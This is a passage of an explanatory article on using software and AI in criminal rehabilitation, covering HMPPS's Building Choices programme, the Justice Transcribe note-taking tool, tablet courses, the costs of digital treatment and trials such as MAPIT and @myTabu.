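# Human oversight of automated treatment and outcome evaluation in criminal rehabilitation

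## Rehabilitation programmes and the parts a machine can take over

A rehabilitation programme is a structured course of treatment that aims to reduce a convicted person's reoffending. Most programmes use cognitive behavioural methods, which teach people to notice the thoughts and feelings that come before an offence and to practise other responses. A public agency chooses the participants, who take the programme in prison or under supervision in the community, and is responsible for the results. In England and Wales the agency is His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS). Its prisons recorded 5,456 programme starts and 4,908 completions in the year to March 2025, according to *Prison Education and Accredited Programme Statistics 2024* (2025).

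Staff have traditionally done nearly all the work around a programme, from the first interview to the last report. Software now does some of this work, and suppliers and governments propose automating more of it.

### What a programme treats, and in whom

Most modern programmes follow the risk-need-responsivity model, which the Canadian psychologists Donald Andrews and James Bonta developed. The risk principle is that people who are more likely to reoffend should get more intensive treatment. The need principle is that treatment should target the factors in a person's life that are linked to offending and can change. The responsivity principle is that staff should use techniques that work for most people, chiefly cognitive behavioural ones, and adapt them to the individual's memory, reading ability, history of trauma or home circumstances.

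A dynamic risk factor, which many practitioners call a criminogenic need, is one that can change. Prison Reform Trust's *Offender Management and Sentence Planning* (2018) lists substance misuse, employment, accommodation, thinking and attitudes as examples. Treatment cannot change static factors, such as age and criminal history. A score built only from static factors can identify the people most likely to reoffend, but it gives a facilitator nothing to work on, and successful treatment does not lower it.

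The model's principles also require different information. The risk principle requires a prediction, which a formula can supply. The need principle requires a judgement about what drives this person's offending, and the responsivity principle requires some familiarity with the person.

HMPPS seeks accreditation for a programme before adopting it widely. An independent panel of experts checks that the programme targets the right people, works on the right things and is delivered in a way likely to reduce reoffending, then makes a recommendation to HMPPS. Accreditation therefore covers a programme's theory and design but not its results. For example, the panel recommended HMPPS's newest programme, Building Choices, in 2023 so that the agency could test the design on a small scale. Accreditation also does not require a human teacher, since HMPPS's accredited courses include Breaking Free Online,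 an eight-session digital programme for drug and alcohol problems.

### One participant's path

Building Choices has replaced most of the earlier HMPPS programmes, and people deliver all of it. Suppose a 30-year-old man in prison for assault is a candidate.

First, a formula called the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, now renamed the All Reoffending Predictor, uses an offender's age, gender and criminal history to estimate the likelihood of reoffending within 12 and 24 months. The Building Choices programme requires medium risk or above, and a score of 50% or more on this scale meets that requirement. Offenders can also qualify through instruments that predict violent or sexual reoffending, or through a structured staff judgement about domestic abuse. Scoring is the step where software has the longest record. The Offender Assessment System (OASys), the wider risk and needs assessment that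 contains the scale, dates from 2002. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) classes OASys as a statistical tool, not as AI, and adds that such tools need revalidation as offending patterns change.

The Programme Needs Identifier then rates his dynamic risk factors in four areas, which are thinking, relationships, self-management and sexual interests. Under the thresholds in HMPPS's *The Next Generation of Accredited Programmes* (2025), a total of 0 to 2 means low need and usually leads to other help, while 3 or more can lead to Building Choices. *The Next Generation of Accredited Offending Behaviour Programmes* (Love, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation of the first trial, reports that staff found the tool quick because it draws on answers already in OASys. Several also said that some OASys records were overdue for an update,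 which a faster calculation does not fix. For a prisoner with more than two years left to serve, the normal interval between updates is two years.

Next, staff meet him to ask about his health, relationships, identity and ways of learning. Software could present the same questions and store the answers. In the trial, though, some staff wanted more than one meeting to spot learning difficulties, and HMPPS later strengthened its guidance on people who mask them. A questionnaire that takes each answer at face value would be poor at detecting these difficulties.

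The man has medium risk and medium need, so he goes to the moderate-intensity version. It has 21 group sessions and 5 individual ones, about 58 hours in all. The high-intensity version has 46 group sessions and 6 individual ones, about 121 hours in all, and is for people with high need who are also at high or very high risk.

| Module | What participants work on | Group sessions, moderate | Group sessions, high |
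|---|---|---|---|
| Getting Ready | Trust, calming techniques, readiness for the course | none | 15 |
| Getting Started | Goals and curiosity about change | 2 | 2 |
| Managing Myself | Emotions, thoughts and impulses | 6 | 9 |
| Managing Life's Problems | Problem solving and assertiveness | 4 | 7 |
| People Around Me | Relationships and the influence of others | 6 | 9 |
| Bringing It All Together | A plan for life after the programme | 3 | 4 |

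Software can recommend a version of a programme or make the decision itself. The calculation may be identical, but a recommendation binds no one until a staff member agrees to it. Even with staff involved, this difference can become small. Some court staff who tried the new assessment described it as a tick-box exercise that limited their professional judgement. But the trial also included cases that the thresholds did not settle. One participant's risk score fell from medium to low between his referral and his first session. Five people in the community had high needs but joined moderate groups, because HMPPS offers the high-intensity version only in prison.

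Entry rules also change with staffing. In February 2025 HMPPS temporarily tightened them to clear a backlog, so that most candidates needed both a 50% reoffending score and a sign of serious risk. Someone has to update a system that decides on places whenever the rules change. A place must also be available. *Interventions Guidance* (2024), written for parole panels, leaves it to a prison offender manager to find one, if necessary by seeking a transfer to another prison.

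In the sessions, facilitators explain ideas such as how arousal builds before an outburst, and participants rehearse skills, log their practice and talk about their own histories. New facilitators in the trial trained for up to 13 and a half days. Software can deliver the explanations and exercises as content written in advance and the same for everyone. A chatbot, which generates its replies with a language model, can also hold a conversation, for instance by asking how a week's practice went and responding to the answer. The group itself, in which participants said they felt safe and supported by the facilitators, is harder to copy. Love and colleagues also measured the working alliance, meaning the bond between participant and facilitator and their agreement on goals and tasks, and reported that it was good.

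Facilitators and participants record progress before and after the course on the Success Wheel, a set of ratings for areas such as self-management and relationships. These ratings are proxy outcomes, quick measures used in place of reoffending. Software can gather and summarise them and flag participants who seem to be struggling. People need to interpret the results carefully, because researchers have validated the Success Wheel only for people convicted of sexual offences, and a better score at the end may not be due to the course. After the course, the participant meets his probation practitioner and others to discuss what he has learnt and what support he needs. *Interventions Guidance* warns parole panels that the reporting process is not intended to assess "changed behaviour". The same caution applies to machine-written summaries.

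In the last step, long after the final session, analysts compare proven reoffending among participants with that of similar people who did not take the programme. Proven reoffending means new offences within a set period that lead to a formal sanction. The Justice Data Lab, a Ministry of Justice service, publishes such matched analyses. Software can also select the comparison group, run the statistics and draft the conclusion. The Building Choices trial could not provide this kind of reoffending comparison. Of the 78 people who started, 53 finished, and Love and colleagues set out to learn whether the programme ran as planned and showed promise.

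### Three arrangements of human involvement

The amount of human attention each of these tasks gets depends as much on the agency's choice as on the software.

In the strictest arrangement, a person approves each output before it takes effect. *January Product Updates*, from Recidiviz, a US nonprofit that builds software for corrections agencies, describes labels on AI-generated text and a requirement for human review, meaning that a person examines the output and can change it. An override occurs when a staff member replaces the system's output with their own.

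In a looser arrangement, the system acts first, and a person monitors it and can step in. The Change Companies' *AI in Corrections* gives the example of Atlas, the company's digital platform, which produces progress summaries and colour-coded alerts for staff after a participant completes exercises. Safety then depends on whether the alerts flag the right problems and whether staff have time to act on them.

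Finally, an agency can let the system act and review its work only when somebody complains. Participants must then notice a mistake, realise that it matters and find a way to report it from a cell or a probation office. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues point out that people with limited digital literacy, language barriers or cognitive impairments may be at a particular disadvantage with AI systems. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that such a system works.

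One product can combine all of these arrangements. A tablet course might teach a lesson without supervision, send alerts to a monitored inbox and require a signature before it records a completion. The signature can have the gravest consequences. In Massachusetts, prisoners can earn time off their sentences through programmes, and the Massachusetts Department of Correction (2026) now offers an app in which people track what they have earned.

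Oversight may also work differently in practice than on paper. Staff with heavy caseloads may accept outputs without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias. If they approve everything, outputs are in effect reviewed only when someone complains, even though the agency never decided to work that way.

### Where things stand in late 2026

McClory-Tiarks and colleagues found in July 2026 that the use of AI in probation in England and Wales was still limited to administrative help. The largest example is Justice Transcribe, which summarised more than 800,000 meetings between October 2025 and June 2026 and reportedly halved note-taking time. The government's digital roadmap, *Prisons and probation*, records its national launch in April 2026, alongside online check-ins and a new sentence-planning service that is part of the system replacing OASys. Prediction is also growing. The Ministry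 of Justice describes AI that estimates the risk a person poses and informs decisions about tighter supervision. Such estimates matter more under the reforms of 1 October 2026, which put more emphasis on targeting probation's resources by risk and need, as Thornden-Edwards (2026) explained in *Implementation of the Sentencing Act 2026 and associated changes to probation practice*.

People still deliver the treatment in Building Choices. In summer 2026, the Ministry of Justice (2026) advertised four posts on a second delivery team at The Verne, a prison in Dorset, because demand for places was high.

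American prisons and jails are giving the people they hold more direct access to software. CJTTEC, a US centre that evaluates criminal justice technology, reports in its brief *Tablet Programs in Corrections* that more than 30 state corrections departments and hundreds of local jails had issued tablets by 2025, some with cognitive behavioural modules. Chatbots have followed. ViaPath Technologies (2026) has piloted ViaChat, a career-guidance chatbot, in a Kentucky jail. Some chatbots reach prisoners outside any agency's programme. In The Marshall Project's *My Dad Is in Prison. Here’s Why I Built an AI Chatbot* (2026), a technology analyst describes building a tool that lets his father, a prisoner in Missouri, send prompts to a chatbot from his tablet. In *The Good-Enough Therapy Bot?*, the Center for Justice Innovation warned in October 2026 that reliance on such tools was growing faster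 than the standards that should govern them.

No prison or probation agency is publicly known to let software both treat people and judge the results without staff. The published record is mostly British and American, so a case elsewhere may have gone unnoticed. New Mexico is the closest known example. Correctional News' *New Mexico Corrections Department’s Tablet-Based Programming is Paying Off* (2026) presents participants' own answers about Atlas as evidence of success, with 89% saying it helped them work toward their goals. Those answers are proxy outcomes, and the supplier describes its AI features as information for staff, who keep the decisions. In 2025 a government-commissioned sentencing review in England and Wales suggested going further, with an AI assistant that would combine help and judgement in one product by giving low-risk people basic support, writing their rehabilitation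 plans and predicting breaches of their conditions.

The case for going further rests on cost, reach and consistency. Many facilities are short of staff and classrooms, a tablet can offer a course when no instructor is free, and fixed content does not vary with the skill of whoever is on shift. Opponents answer that treatment depends on relationships, that a machine may mishandle someone in danger, and that responsibility for its errors can be split among developers, agencies and front-line staff. Nellis, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Probation Services*, fears supervision that collects ever more data about people "without ever fully recognising them" as persons. The Government Office for Science's *Emerging technologies for offender rehabilitation* (2026) reports that experts saw good evidence for apps and chatbots that support the relationship between probation staff and the people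 they supervise rather than replace it, though the experts met in October 2024 and much newer chatbots are now in use. Even The Change Companies, which sells Atlas, advises in *Leveraging tablets to improve therapeutic outcomes for adults in custody* that tablet content should not replace treatment from skilled staff. But the Center for Justice Innovation's *Sympathy for the Robots* (2026) argues that AI is reproducing harmful patterns that human practitioners created. Software also looks much stronger when the alternative is a waiting list than when it is a trained facilitator with time to spare. Reoffending results would help settle the question, but CJTTEC calls the evidence on tablet programmes mixed, and the Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* advises agencies to demand independent validation before they rely on a supplier's claims.

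## Working out what automation saves and whom it reaches

Probation in England and Wales has too few staff for the work that the courts and its own rules require. This shortage is the best argument for automating part of the job. *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports that in July 2025 HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS) expected to be about 3,150 full-time staff short in 2026-27. It needed roughly 15,000 for sentence management, which means supervising a person from the start of a sentence to the end. The shortfall already allowed for planned recruitment and reduced supervision of lower-risk people.

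The real gap may be larger. HMPPS estimates how many staff it needs from the time each task takes. It surveyed staff about these times, then adjusted some of their answers, for example where it judged that training would make people faster. Using the times staff reported would add about 1,500 staff to the gap. HMPPS has misjudged these timings before. Its 2024 analysis found that it had underestimated the staff required by about 5,400, which suggests that the service had been running with around half the people it needed.

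Recruitment is a slow remedy. In its business strategy for 2026 to 2029, HMPPS commits to taking on at least 1,300 trainee probation officers in 2026-27, but the qualification takes up to 27 months full time, so someone who starts in autumn 2026 may not qualify until around the end of 2028. By contrast, an agency can offer existing software to another thousand people within weeks and at little extra cost.

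These figures cover the staff who supervise people but not the facilitators who run programmes. The shortage still affects treatment, because since January 2022 HMPPS has let local probation units pause accredited programmes and some other rehabilitative work when workloads get too high. In an average month of 2024-25, 46 of the 108 units were not delivering all the supervision work HMPPS requires, though some may not have paused programmes.

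The strongest argument for automation is that many people who could benefit from treatment will get none, or will get it late, and software could offer them something for a small fraction of the price of a group course. The Ministry of Justice estimates the social and economic cost of adult reoffending at about £20.9 billion a year, so even a very small effect could repay the expense if it reached enough people.

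What automation saves depends on what the software replaces. Automating paperwork frees staff time and leaves the participant's treatment unchanged. If the software takes over sessions, the treatment itself changes, and a lower price means little until someone knows how much of the benefit remains.

### Staff time: Justice Transcribe

Justice Transcribe is the best-documented case of software that frees staff time. It transcribes supervision meetings and drafts a structured summary of each for the case record. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer* reports that more than 12,000 officers have the tool and that it summarised over 1.5 million meetings between 7 October 2025 and 14 September 2026.

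The best-known estimate of the transcription tool's value is 450,000 hours saved a year. The National Audit Office cites this figure in *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities for improving public sector productivity*, which announced a case study of the tool in October 2026. The estimate comes from the Ministry of Justice and HMPPS, not the auditors, and the ministry's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) describes it as a modelled forecast. The model combines assumptions about how many staff adopt the tool, how much time it saves per meeting and how many meetings take place each year.

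HMPPS's working assumption is that the tool saves around 10 minutes per meeting. At that rate, saving 450,000 hours a year would require 2.7 million meetings. Actual use is close to that. The ministry's count rose from about 800,000 on 2 June to about 1.5 million on 14 September, a pace of roughly 2.5 million a year. That would save about 410,000 hours a year if the 10-minute figure is right.

The 10-minute figure is the weaker part of the calculation. The Ministry of Justice's August release calls the total illustrative and says it does not account for differences in meeting length, meeting type, user practice or summary quality. If the true saving were 5 minutes, the forecast would fall to 225,000 hours. The pilot results do not settle the matter, because the Ministry of Justice reported a 75% cut in note-taking time while McClory-Tiarks and colleagues passed on a figure of about half.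 A 10-minute saving would mean that officers had previously spent about 13 minutes on each set of notes if the first figure is right, or 20 minutes if the second is. Timing a sample of officers with and without the tool would be a cheap way to measure the saving, and HMPPS's past trouble with task timings is a good reason to do it.

The Ministry of Justice's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* gives the forecast saving as 18,750 calendar days, which is 450,000 hours divided by 24. Officers do not work 24-hour days. If the forecast is accurate and a full-time officer works about 1,600 hours a year after leave, the saving equals some 280 posts, or about 9% of the projected gap of 3,150. Shared among 12,000 officers, it comes to roughly one working week each per year. That is a useful gain from a single tool, but HMPPS is trying to cut workloads by 25%, and 280 posts are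 about 2% of the sentence management staff it needs.

Much less is known about the tool's mistakes. The ministry's usage releases and its *AI Action Plan Explorer* give no error rate, and the explorer lists the tool's entry in the government's register of algorithms as still in progress. By 2 June, staff had left more than 63,000 reviews in the app, averaging 4.7 out of 5, although the ministry cautions that these are voluntary and may not represent all users. Satisfied users may also have missed errors, because a fluent summary can leave out a threat or attribute a remark to the wrong person without looking wrong.

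Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* reports a warning from the legal charity JUSTICE about similar software that social workers use. Some tools fill gaps left by silence or poor audio with invented text, and others delete the recording within 30 days by default, so nobody can check disputed words later. This is not evidence that Justice Transcribe does either. But probation notes can inform decisions about risk and recall to prison, so an agency should know its tool's error rate and how long the tool keeps the audio. It should also subtract the minutes officers spend correcting drafts from the minutes the tool saves.

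The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement* says that the tool frees time for work that contributes directly to public protection and rehabilitation, and HMPPS wants practitioners to spend longer on "meaningful work". Both are statements of purpose. The published usage data count meetings but do not record what an officer did with the 10 minutes afterwards.

Several other demands compete for the time that automation saves. Probation officers were working at 118% of capacity on average in 2024-25, so the first hours saved may only reduce their overload. That could still be worthwhile if fewer of them resign. New cases will take up more of the saved time. The National reported in October 2026 that 1,350 prisoners had already left under an early release scheme that would eventually cover some 4,500. Probation will have to supervise many of those 4,500 closely.

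According to the National Audit Office's *Ministry of Justice 2025-26* (2026), the ministry must also save £356 million over the current spending period, partly through digital reform. An hour saved on notes reduces the wage bill only if the agency employs fewer people, and then that hour is no longer available for rehabilitation. A business case therefore double-counts the hour if it claims both a wage saving and more time for rehabilitation.

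### Replacing contact: Atlas and MAPIT

Software that delivers sessions could bring larger savings, because sessions take up so much staff time. Even the moderate version of Building Choices takes about 58 hours of staff time.

New Mexico's corrections department has given about 5,500 people access to Atlas, the tablet platform described earlier, and they have completed about 48,000 sessions. Few prison systems could arrange that many extra classroom sessions at short notice.

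The totals average just under nine sessions per person with access. Everyone might have done about nine sessions, or a tenth of the people might have done nearly all of them while the rest tried one and stopped. It matters which of these happened, and whether the people who did the most sessions were at high risk of reoffending or likely to do well anyway.

A more fundamental problem is that usage figures do not measure benefit. Someone who completes a session may have learnt a skill, or may have tapped through the screens to pass the time or earn a reward. The supplier's satisfaction survey has the same limit, and neither source shows what Atlas users would have done without the tablets. Agencies can be tempted to overlook this because completions are easy to count and often appear in their targets. HMPPS, for instance, includes accredited programme completions among its main indicators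 of success in probation. A cheap course that many people finish would improve that indicator even if it changed nobody's behaviour.

A randomised trial can get closer to an answer. One such trial tested the Motivational Assessment Program to Initiate Treatment (MAPIT), a computer program designed to persuade people on probation who used drugs to enter treatment. MAPIT borrowed from motivational interviewing, a counselling style in which the interviewer draws out a person's own reasons for changing, and used fixed rules to match its feedback to the user's answers. The trial predates generative AI, so it tested a scripted program and is not direct evidence about today's chatbots.

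In *Effectiveness of a computerized motivational intervention on treatment initiation and substance use* (Lerch, Walters and colleagues, 2017), researchers in Baltimore and Dallas randomly assigned 316 probationers to a computerized motivational program (104 people), in-person motivational interviewing (103) or the usual probation intake (109). Two months later, the computer group was more likely than the usual-intake group to report having started treatment. The in-person group also did somewhat better than the usual-intake group, but the difference could have been due to chance. Neither approach reduced drug use compared with usual intake.

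The computer program appears to have done about as well as the interviewer at this brief, narrow task. Each was compared with usual intake, and although the program's result was statistically significant and the interviewer's just missed significance, that does not establish a difference between them. Self-reported treatment entry does not appear to have led to less drug use during the study.

In *Cost and cost-effectiveness of computerized vs. in-person motivational interventions in the criminal justice system*, Cowell, Zarkin and colleagues (2018) calculated that the computerized program cost $79.37 per participant and the in-person version $134.27, a saving of about $55, or 41%. Compared with usual intake, the computerized program cost $6.70 per participant for each percentage point it added to the chance of starting treatment, or about $670 for each additional person who started.

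Two details of the costing apply to other projects. Appointment reminders made up a large share of the cost in both versions, so replacing the interviewer removed only part of the expense. The main calculation also left out start-up costs and any licence fee to recover software development costs, and an agency that buys a commercial product will probably pay both.

### The cost of preventing one person from reoffending

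The cost of preventing one person from reoffending gives a fairer comparison between a cheap, weak programme and an expensive, stronger one than cost per participant or per session. It equals the cost per starter divided by the product of the share of starters who finish and the fall in reoffending among finishers.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an in-person course costs £2,000 per starter, 70% of starters complete it, and the reoffending rate among completers falls by 5 percentage points. Out of 1,000 starters, 700 complete the course and 35 fewer people reoffend. The total cost is £2 million, or about £57,000 per person kept from reoffending.

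Suppose that a digital course costs £200 per starter, a tenth of the price, and reduces reoffending by 1 percentage point among completers. Suppose also that only 27% of starters complete it, which is low but conceivable given the heavy dropout in @myTabu, a German trial of an online programme for people convicted of sexual offences against children. Out of 1,000 starters, 270 finish and 2.7 fewer people reoffend. The total cost is £200,000, or about £74,000 per reoffender avoided. That is about 30% more per reoffender avoided than the course that costs ten times as much per starter.

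| Invented scenario | Cost per starter | Share who complete | Fall in reoffending among completers | Cost per reoffender avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-person course | £2,000 | 70% | 5 points | £57,000 |
| Digital course | £200 | 27% | 1 point | £74,000 |
| Digital, slightly more effective | £200 | 27% | 1.3 points | £57,000 |
| Digital, more people finish | £200 | 35% | 1 point | £57,000 |
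| Digital, with £100 of staff review | £300 | 27% | 1 point | £111,000 |

Small improvements could reverse this result. The digital course breaks even if its effect rises from 1 point to about 1.3, or if 35% of starters complete it instead of 27%. A supplier could reasonably argue that better reminders or a little coaching would achieve either, though coaching would also raise the price. An agency therefore cannot decide on the low price or the small effect alone.

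The tenfold difference in price is an assumption. In MAPIT, the computer version cost 59% as much as the in-person one. The intervention was short and had little staff time to remove, so a long group course should offer a bigger saving. But an agency that keeps staff for enrolment, reminders and technical help may spend far more than £200 per starter on its digital course.

The sum also assumes that starting a course has no effect on people who drop out. Even a small error in this assumption matters for the digital course, because 73% of starters drop out and the total benefit is so small. If failing the course discouraged them and raised their reoffending by just under 0.4 points, this would cancel out the benefit among completers. In the in-person example, reoffending among dropouts would have to rise by almost 12 points to do the same.

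### Costs that business cases often leave out

The most obvious cost left out is human review. Suppose that in the invented example, having staff read flagged answers, call people who have stopped logging in and check completions costs £100 per starter. The cost per reoffender avoided rises to about £111,000, and the effect needed to break even rises to about 1.9 points. Reviewing alerts can also take up much of the time automation was supposed to free, but an agency that skips the review to save money also changes how safe the programme is.

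Much of the cost of security and maintenance, by contrast, is fixed. A prison needs locked-down devices, a protected network and someone to update both. Records of drug use or violent thoughts are also damaging if they leak. If these fixed costs came to £500,000, they would add £100 per starter with 5,000 starters and £10 with 50,000. The argument from scale is right for these costs, so a small agency may do better to share a system than to commission its own.

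Weak effects take very large samples to detect. In the example, a 1-point fall in reoffending among completers is a fall of only 0.27 points across everyone who starts. If 30% of people would otherwise reoffend, a standard trial would need about 450,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. The entire probation caseload in England and Wales was 241,540 in March 2025. The in-person course, with a fall of 3.5 points across all starters, would need about 2,700 people per group. An agency could spend years on a digital programme without learning whether it falls just above or just below the break-even point. It can still test for larger effects, and it can measure completion precisely within months.

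Errors are the hardest cost to include when calculating savings. Some are minor, such as a lesson that fails to load. Others are serious, such as a missed disclosure of suicidal thoughts or a completion record that wrongly helps or harms someone's chance of release. Serious errors may be rare, but a system that reaches 50,000 people will produce more of them than one that reaches 500, and the same fault can affect every user at once. An agency cannot accurately predict what these errors will cost, but it can at least budget for investigating complaints, correcting records, and running sessions in person while the software is out of use.

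### When the alternative is no treatment

Supporters of digital programmes can reasonably reply that the comparison with an in-person course assumes one is available. An in-person course cannot prevent reoffending by someone whose local unit has paused its programmes, or who will leave prison before reaching the front of the queue. For these people, the £57,000 alternative is irrelevant, and the question is whether £74,000 is a reasonable price for one fewer reoffender.

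The reply is strongest when an agency is short of facilitators but has money left over. Suppose the agency in the invented example has £2 million but only enough facilitators for 500 in-person starters. Those places would cost £1 million and lead to 17.5 fewer reoffenders. The other £1 million would pay for 5,000 starters on the digital course and lead to 13.5 fewer reoffenders. Leaving that money unspent because the digital course prevents less reoffending per pound would be a poor decision, unless the agency could use it to train more facilitators soon enough to help.

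The benefit of a digital course depends on what people would otherwise receive, and that needs checking. Sometimes the alternative is an in-person course in four months, and people who take the digital course now may lose their place in the queue. Sometimes it is a shorter conversation with a probation officer, which may have value of its own. The National Audit Office found that HMPPS had not yet evaluated how its recent cuts to supervision affected rehabilitation or public safety, so the agency does not know how much worse reduced contact is than the full service. If the digital course is also untested, any comparison between it and reduced contact will depend on assumptions about both.

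The shortage is also within the agency's control. HMPPS set its recruitment targets below the number of officers it estimated it would need, partly because of limits on money and training capacity. If managers buy a digital course because they lack facilitators, and later decline to hire any because they have the course, they maintain the shortage that makes the reply true. An agency that relies on this reply should publish the number of in-person places each year alongside the number of digital users. If in-person places fall as digital use rises, the software is replacing treatment and must meet the harder test of the £57,000 comparison.

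## Delivering a fixed programme by computer

A digital programme's value for money depends on how many people finish it and how much it changes them. Researchers have measured completion rates fairly well and found them low, but they know much less about how much the programmes change people. Many of the controlled trials date from before 2018, and a recent German trial of the @myTabu programme found no effect on its main measure of risk.

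@myTabu is for people under supervision in the community who have been convicted of sexually abusing children or of offences involving abuse images. Many of them cannot find treatment. The trial plan, *@myTabu* (Fromberger, Schröder and colleagues, 2021), cites a survey in which 87% of psychotherapists said they would not treat someone who had sexually abused a child. The programme's makers have described how it works in unusual detail, so it is a good example of how a fixed course runs.

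### How the software runs a course

The digital programme @myTabu has six modules of four sessions each, in a fixed order. The modules cover motivation, supervision and relationships, emotions, problem solving, attitudes that excuse offending, and sexuality. Each session takes about an hour, and at one session a week the course should last 24 weeks.

In the problem-solving module, for example, a participant logs in from a phone or computer and starts with a recap of the last session. Short texts and videos explain a seven-step plan for dealing with problems. A fictional fellow participant, voiced by an actor, describes his experience. The participant then practises on case studies, sorting problems he can change from those he cannot. Each item opens only after he has marked the previous one as read or completed its exercise.

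The software marks some exercises, such as multiple-choice questions, and replies automatically. A human coach reads the answers to 29 others and writes back, which makes the programme guided. According to the trial's *Supplementary materials*, coaches chose from prepared templates for each exercise and replied within 36 hours. Participants could also send messages to their coach or their supervision officer.

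The next session stays locked until a week has passed and the participant has completed the guided exercises. This stops people from clicking through the course in an afternoon. However, a slow coach can hold up the treatment, so an agency that runs a guided programme has to arrange cover for coaches' holidays and illness. In a self-guided programme, only timers and automatic checks can control the pace, and an automatic check can confirm that someone wrote an answer but not that the answer makes sense.

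Tailoring in a fixed programme means choosing between passages written in advance. The @myTabu module on attitudes lists 16 beliefs that people use to excuse sexual offences against children, and each participant picks three to work on. Journey to Change, an American programme for people who have committed domestic violence, goes further by giving individual feedback based on a theory that people change in stages. Under this theory, someone who denies having a problem needs different advice from someone already trying to stop. With either method, a participant who hides his real difficulties can end up with the wrong material.

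It is harder for participants to answer honestly when a supervision officer can read their answers, because someone who admits to a worsening problem may reasonably expect consequences. @myTabu gave supervision officers a page showing each participant's progress and his raw answers to the main risk questionnaire. The researchers told participants about this beforehand, for ethical reasons.

Fixed content is easier to oversee because people can check all of it before anyone uses it, which an agency cannot do with a chatbot's replies. Lawyers at the University of Cologne, for example, reviewed the @myTabu material in advance.

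### Three results that sound alike

Suppliers and reviewers may call a digital programme effective on the strength of three quite different results.

A trial may show that participants did as well with the software as with a counsellor. This supports replacing the counsellor only if the counsellor's sessions work. If they achieve nothing, software that also achieves nothing will match them. The trial must also be large enough to detect a difference that matters, because a small trial will often show no significant difference between a good treatment and a poor one.

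Another is that participants did better with the programme than with a placebo, a course of similar length and appearance on an unrelated subject. People often improve after any course because they expect to, because somebody pays attention to them, or because they started at a bad moment. A placebo group improves for the same reasons, so any extra gain in the programme group comes from the content. Without that extra gain, the trial has not shown that the content helps, even if everyone's scores improved.

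The third result is that a smaller proportion of participants reoffended than of similar people who did not take the programme. Agencies are paying for this result, and neither of the other two establishes it. A programme could have the same attendance as sessions with a counsellor, and produce better questionnaire scores than a placebo, without reducing reoffending.

### Trials against usual treatment

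*eHealth in Treatment of Offenders in Forensic Mental Health* (Kip, Bouman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 50 studies of technology in the treatment of offenders. The search ended in December 2017, so the trials are at least about nine years old and predate current chatbots. However, the fixed courses they tested are not very different from those now on sale.

The best test of software against a counsellor used the Therapeutic Education System, a US computer course. Its multimedia modules teach people with drug problems to refuse drugs, cope with thoughts of using them and recognise what triggers those thoughts. Chaple and colleagues randomly assigned 494 prisoners with substance use disorders to the computer course or to usual treatment with a counsellor. They found no difference between the groups in attendance or skills acquired.

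If the groups were about equal in size, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call small. A prison with no drug counsellor could reasonably take the result as a reason to try the software. But attendance and coping skills are proxy outcomes, and equal scores on them do not show that either group used fewer drugs or committed fewer offences after release.

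Kip and colleagues rate the prison trial "more effective". Under their scheme, a programme can get that rating if it improves most outcomes and does at least as well as the comparison group, so a computer programme that only matched a counsellor would qualify. Readers who see only the rating might misread it as meaning that the computer programme did better than the counsellor.

The same software was rated "ineffective" in a trial with outpatients who had just begun treatment for drug or alcohol problems and had a criminal record or other involvement with the justice system. The two trials differed in their participants and in what they measured, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. But success in prison is weak evidence that a product will work in the community, where people have access to drugs and more ways to avoid a session.

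Journey to Change combined a computer program with a printed guide. Researchers randomly assigned people convicted of domestic violence to receive it or only their usual treatment, and Kip and colleagues rate the result "more effective". They also list "not effective" among the intervention's disadvantages, which suggests that some outcomes did not improve. The aim was to improve the results of existing domestic violence treatment, so a clear success would support adding the software to a staffed programme but would be little evidence for replacing one.

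The evidence is thinner for Breaking Free Online, HMPPS's accredited drug and alcohol course. The prison study in the 2018 review collected prisoners' views and questionnaire answers but did not assess effectiveness. Researchers have published a protocol for a controlled trial, but no results from any controlled trial are publicly known. Accreditation does not depend on results, so agencies elsewhere cannot take it as proof that the course reduces drug use or offending.

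Early gains can also fade. SafERteens, a tablet program for teenagers who had reported drinking and violence, was rated "more effective" in its first trial report and "ineffective" in a report on the results after 12 months. The teenagers were hospital emergency patients, not convicted offenders, but testing any programme only on its last day can't show whether its gains will last.

### The @myTabu trial

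The @myTabu researchers compared their programme with a placebo course on healthy living, which had modules on exercise, sleep, dreams, nutrition and well-being. Both groups used the same software, with the same number of modules and guided exercises, and had the same coaches. All participants also remained under normal supervision, and about a third were receiving other treatment.

Fromberger, Schröder and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Effectiveness of a web-based intervention for individuals who committed sexual offenses*, a manuscript dated 30 January 2026. It is formatted for The Lancet Digital Health, but no published version is publicly known. The researchers randomly assigned 369 people, 187 to the intervention and 182 to the placebo. They analysed 213 of them, and 99 finished.

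The main outcome available so far is a self-report questionnaire on dynamic risk factors, on which a higher score means greater risk. Fromberger and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups at any point. After the last module, the intervention group scored 0.61 points lower than the placebo group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 points lower to 1.4 points higher. The researchers shortened the questionnaire after the trial began, which can be a warning sign, but the version they had originally planned produced the same result.

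In the intervention group, the median risk score fell from 11 to 9 over the module on emotions. The placebo group, which was learning about sleep at the same stage, had the same two-point fall, from 10 to 8. Without the placebo group, the intervention group's fall could have been mistaken for a treatment effect.

#### Who was in the analysis

Random assignment works because it makes two groups alike at the start. To keep them alike, researchers normally analyse everyone they assigned, including people who drop out. This is called intention to treat. Fromberger and colleagues use this term, but they analysed only people who had completed at least one module, which excluded 80 people from the intervention group and 76 from the placebo group.

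Dropout was almost equal across the groups, which is reassuring, but this does not prove that the same kinds of people left each one. A dull module on motivation may put off different people than a dull module on exercise. The result also applies only to people who completed the first module, who are probably more persistent than an agency's usual caseload.

#### What the trial could have missed

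The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 214 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (0.27 of a standard deviation). They analysed groups of 107 and 106, which reduced that chance to about 50%. Judging by the spread of scores at the start, a small effect would be roughly 2 points on the questionnaire, which lies within the confidence interval.

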